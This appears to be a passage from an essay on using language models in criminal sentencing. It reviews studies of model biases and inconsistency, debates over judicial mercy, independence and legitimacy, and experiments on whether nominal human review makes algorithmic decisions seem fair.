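The newer model was less sensitive to the order than people were, so this bias may be shrinking. Telling GPT-4o to take care and reason thoroughly reduced the effect by about 0.3 points, but no prompt reliably removed it. In people, the extra rating halfway through roughly doubled the effect of the order, so a court that asks judges for a provisional sentence should let them hear all the evidence before they write anything down.

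NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* also reports that models acting as jurors in sexual assault cases were more consistent than people but had the same psychological biases. In a small study with ten runs per prompt, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) asked several models to sentence an embezzler who was either a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist, while in research on people the doctor got about eight months more. The other models that answered showed only small differences between the two sentences, in both directions.

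Liu's results also cast doubt on the models' consistency. When she asked the models how likely a death sentence was in another case, their ratings ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. *LLMs in Court* found that small changes to the prompt or a different model could change the legal conclusion. A country would therefore get consistent sentences only if all its courts used the same model with the same instructions. If each judge chose her own chatbot and wrote her own prompts, some of the noise would come back.

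### What a judge offers besides accuracy

Solove and Matsumi's most important objection to machine sentencing applies even to an accurate tool. They argue that a sentence doesn't necessarily have a correct length, because how long it should be depends on what punishment is for. Software can estimate the risk of reoffending but can't settle how much that risk should count. That seems right, but it doesn't show that each judge should decide this for herself. A legislature could set the weight given to risk in a statute, and software could then apply it the same way everywhere. Judges have a stronger claim to decide in cases the legislature didn't foresee.

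Solove and Matsumi also argue that software favours facts that are easy to quantify. This is still a fair description of a points scale, but a language model can read the clinic's letter. The argument that judges know facts no form records is therefore weaker, and now applies mainly to facts that nobody has written down. A judge can learn these by asking the parent who stole food what happened and following up on the answer. This advantage may also shrink, since Shenzhen's system already suggests questions for the hearing.

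The case for mercy has better evidence. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than people's, but the models didn't balance law and justice. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid. *Judge AI* similarly found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions in a simulated war crimes appeal, while a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not.

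A sentencing judge usually has to do both, because the law gives her a range and she must find a just sentence within it. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and may be less rigid. Judges also show mercy unevenly. Virginia's judges were more lenient with young defendants than the risk score implied, but they gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. Anyone who defends judicial mercy has to accept some of that inequality or find a way to reduce it.

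The defendant may also be entitled to a judge who listens to him, explains the sentence and can still change her mind, whether or not she predicts better than the software. This argument supports a hearing with an attentive judge, but not a judge's signature on a recommendation she hasn't read.

A further reason to keep judges is their independence, which Christoph Winter treats as one of three pillars of liberal democracy that AI judging could put at risk. A government that wants harsher sentences has to persuade, pressure or replace hundreds of judges, some of whom will resist in public. If software decided the sentences, the government might only have to update it once. Even judges who rarely catch errors in ordinary cases could refuse to follow a tool that someone had deliberately made harsher.

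### Good enough compared with what?

In a book edited by Jesper Ryberg and Julian Roberts, Vincent Chiao argues that a sentencing algorithm should be compared with the judges a court actually has, since no court has ideal ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, another chapter in the book, agrees that small improvements are worth having, but objects that nobody can recognise one without knowing the ideal. It therefore asks whether people or machines are better able to reach a legitimate sentence.

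*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases. The recommendations matched the human decisions in 56 to 68 percent of cases, and the models consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. People might see that lean as an improvement if they think parole should mainly help prisoners return to society, or as a dangerous bias if they put public safety first, and the agreement rate can't show which view is right.

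In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law that AI has produced or substantially shaped can have the same legitimacy as law made by people. Avery calls this the "hard" problem and argues that it would remain even if AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery calls accuracy, transparency and accountability "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solving them.

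If software can't legitimately sentence a person, no audit result could justify removing the judge. But the same worry would apply to a judge who signs reasons that software wrote. Someone who thinks a sentence is legitimate whenever it is lawful, well justified and open to appeal won't see legitimacy as a separate hard problem.

### Why people trust a human signature

Legitimacy can also mean that people accept a court's decisions as fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a person, an algorithm, or a person who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The experiments also varied whether that review was thorough or brief (University of Hong Kong, 2026).

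Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than a human judge. Adding a person to review its recommendation closed this gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the combined procedure as less fair than white participants did. A court that cites public trust to justify its safeguard should therefore specify which groups' trust it means.

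Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. This is direct evidence for Green's second objection. If a judge's presence reassures people regardless of how closely she checks, they may trust a court whose judges miss most errors as much as one whose judges catch them. The first court then has little reason to pay for better checking.

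The experiments varied how thorough the review was, but not how many errors it caught. Participants might have reacted differently if they had learned that the judge missed nine errors in ten. They were also evaluating other people's cases, and a defendant facing prison may care more than they did about how long the judge spent on his file.

People don't always insist on a human judge. In an earlier study, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found circumstances in which participants considered a robot court no less fair than a human one. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that reasons tailored to the individual largely closed the perceived fairness gap for public decisions, such as university admissions, that were automated with no human sign-off. But a wrong sentence can also come with tailored reasons. To deserve the public's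 trust, a court that promises a judge will always decide could also publish the share of planted errors its judges catch.
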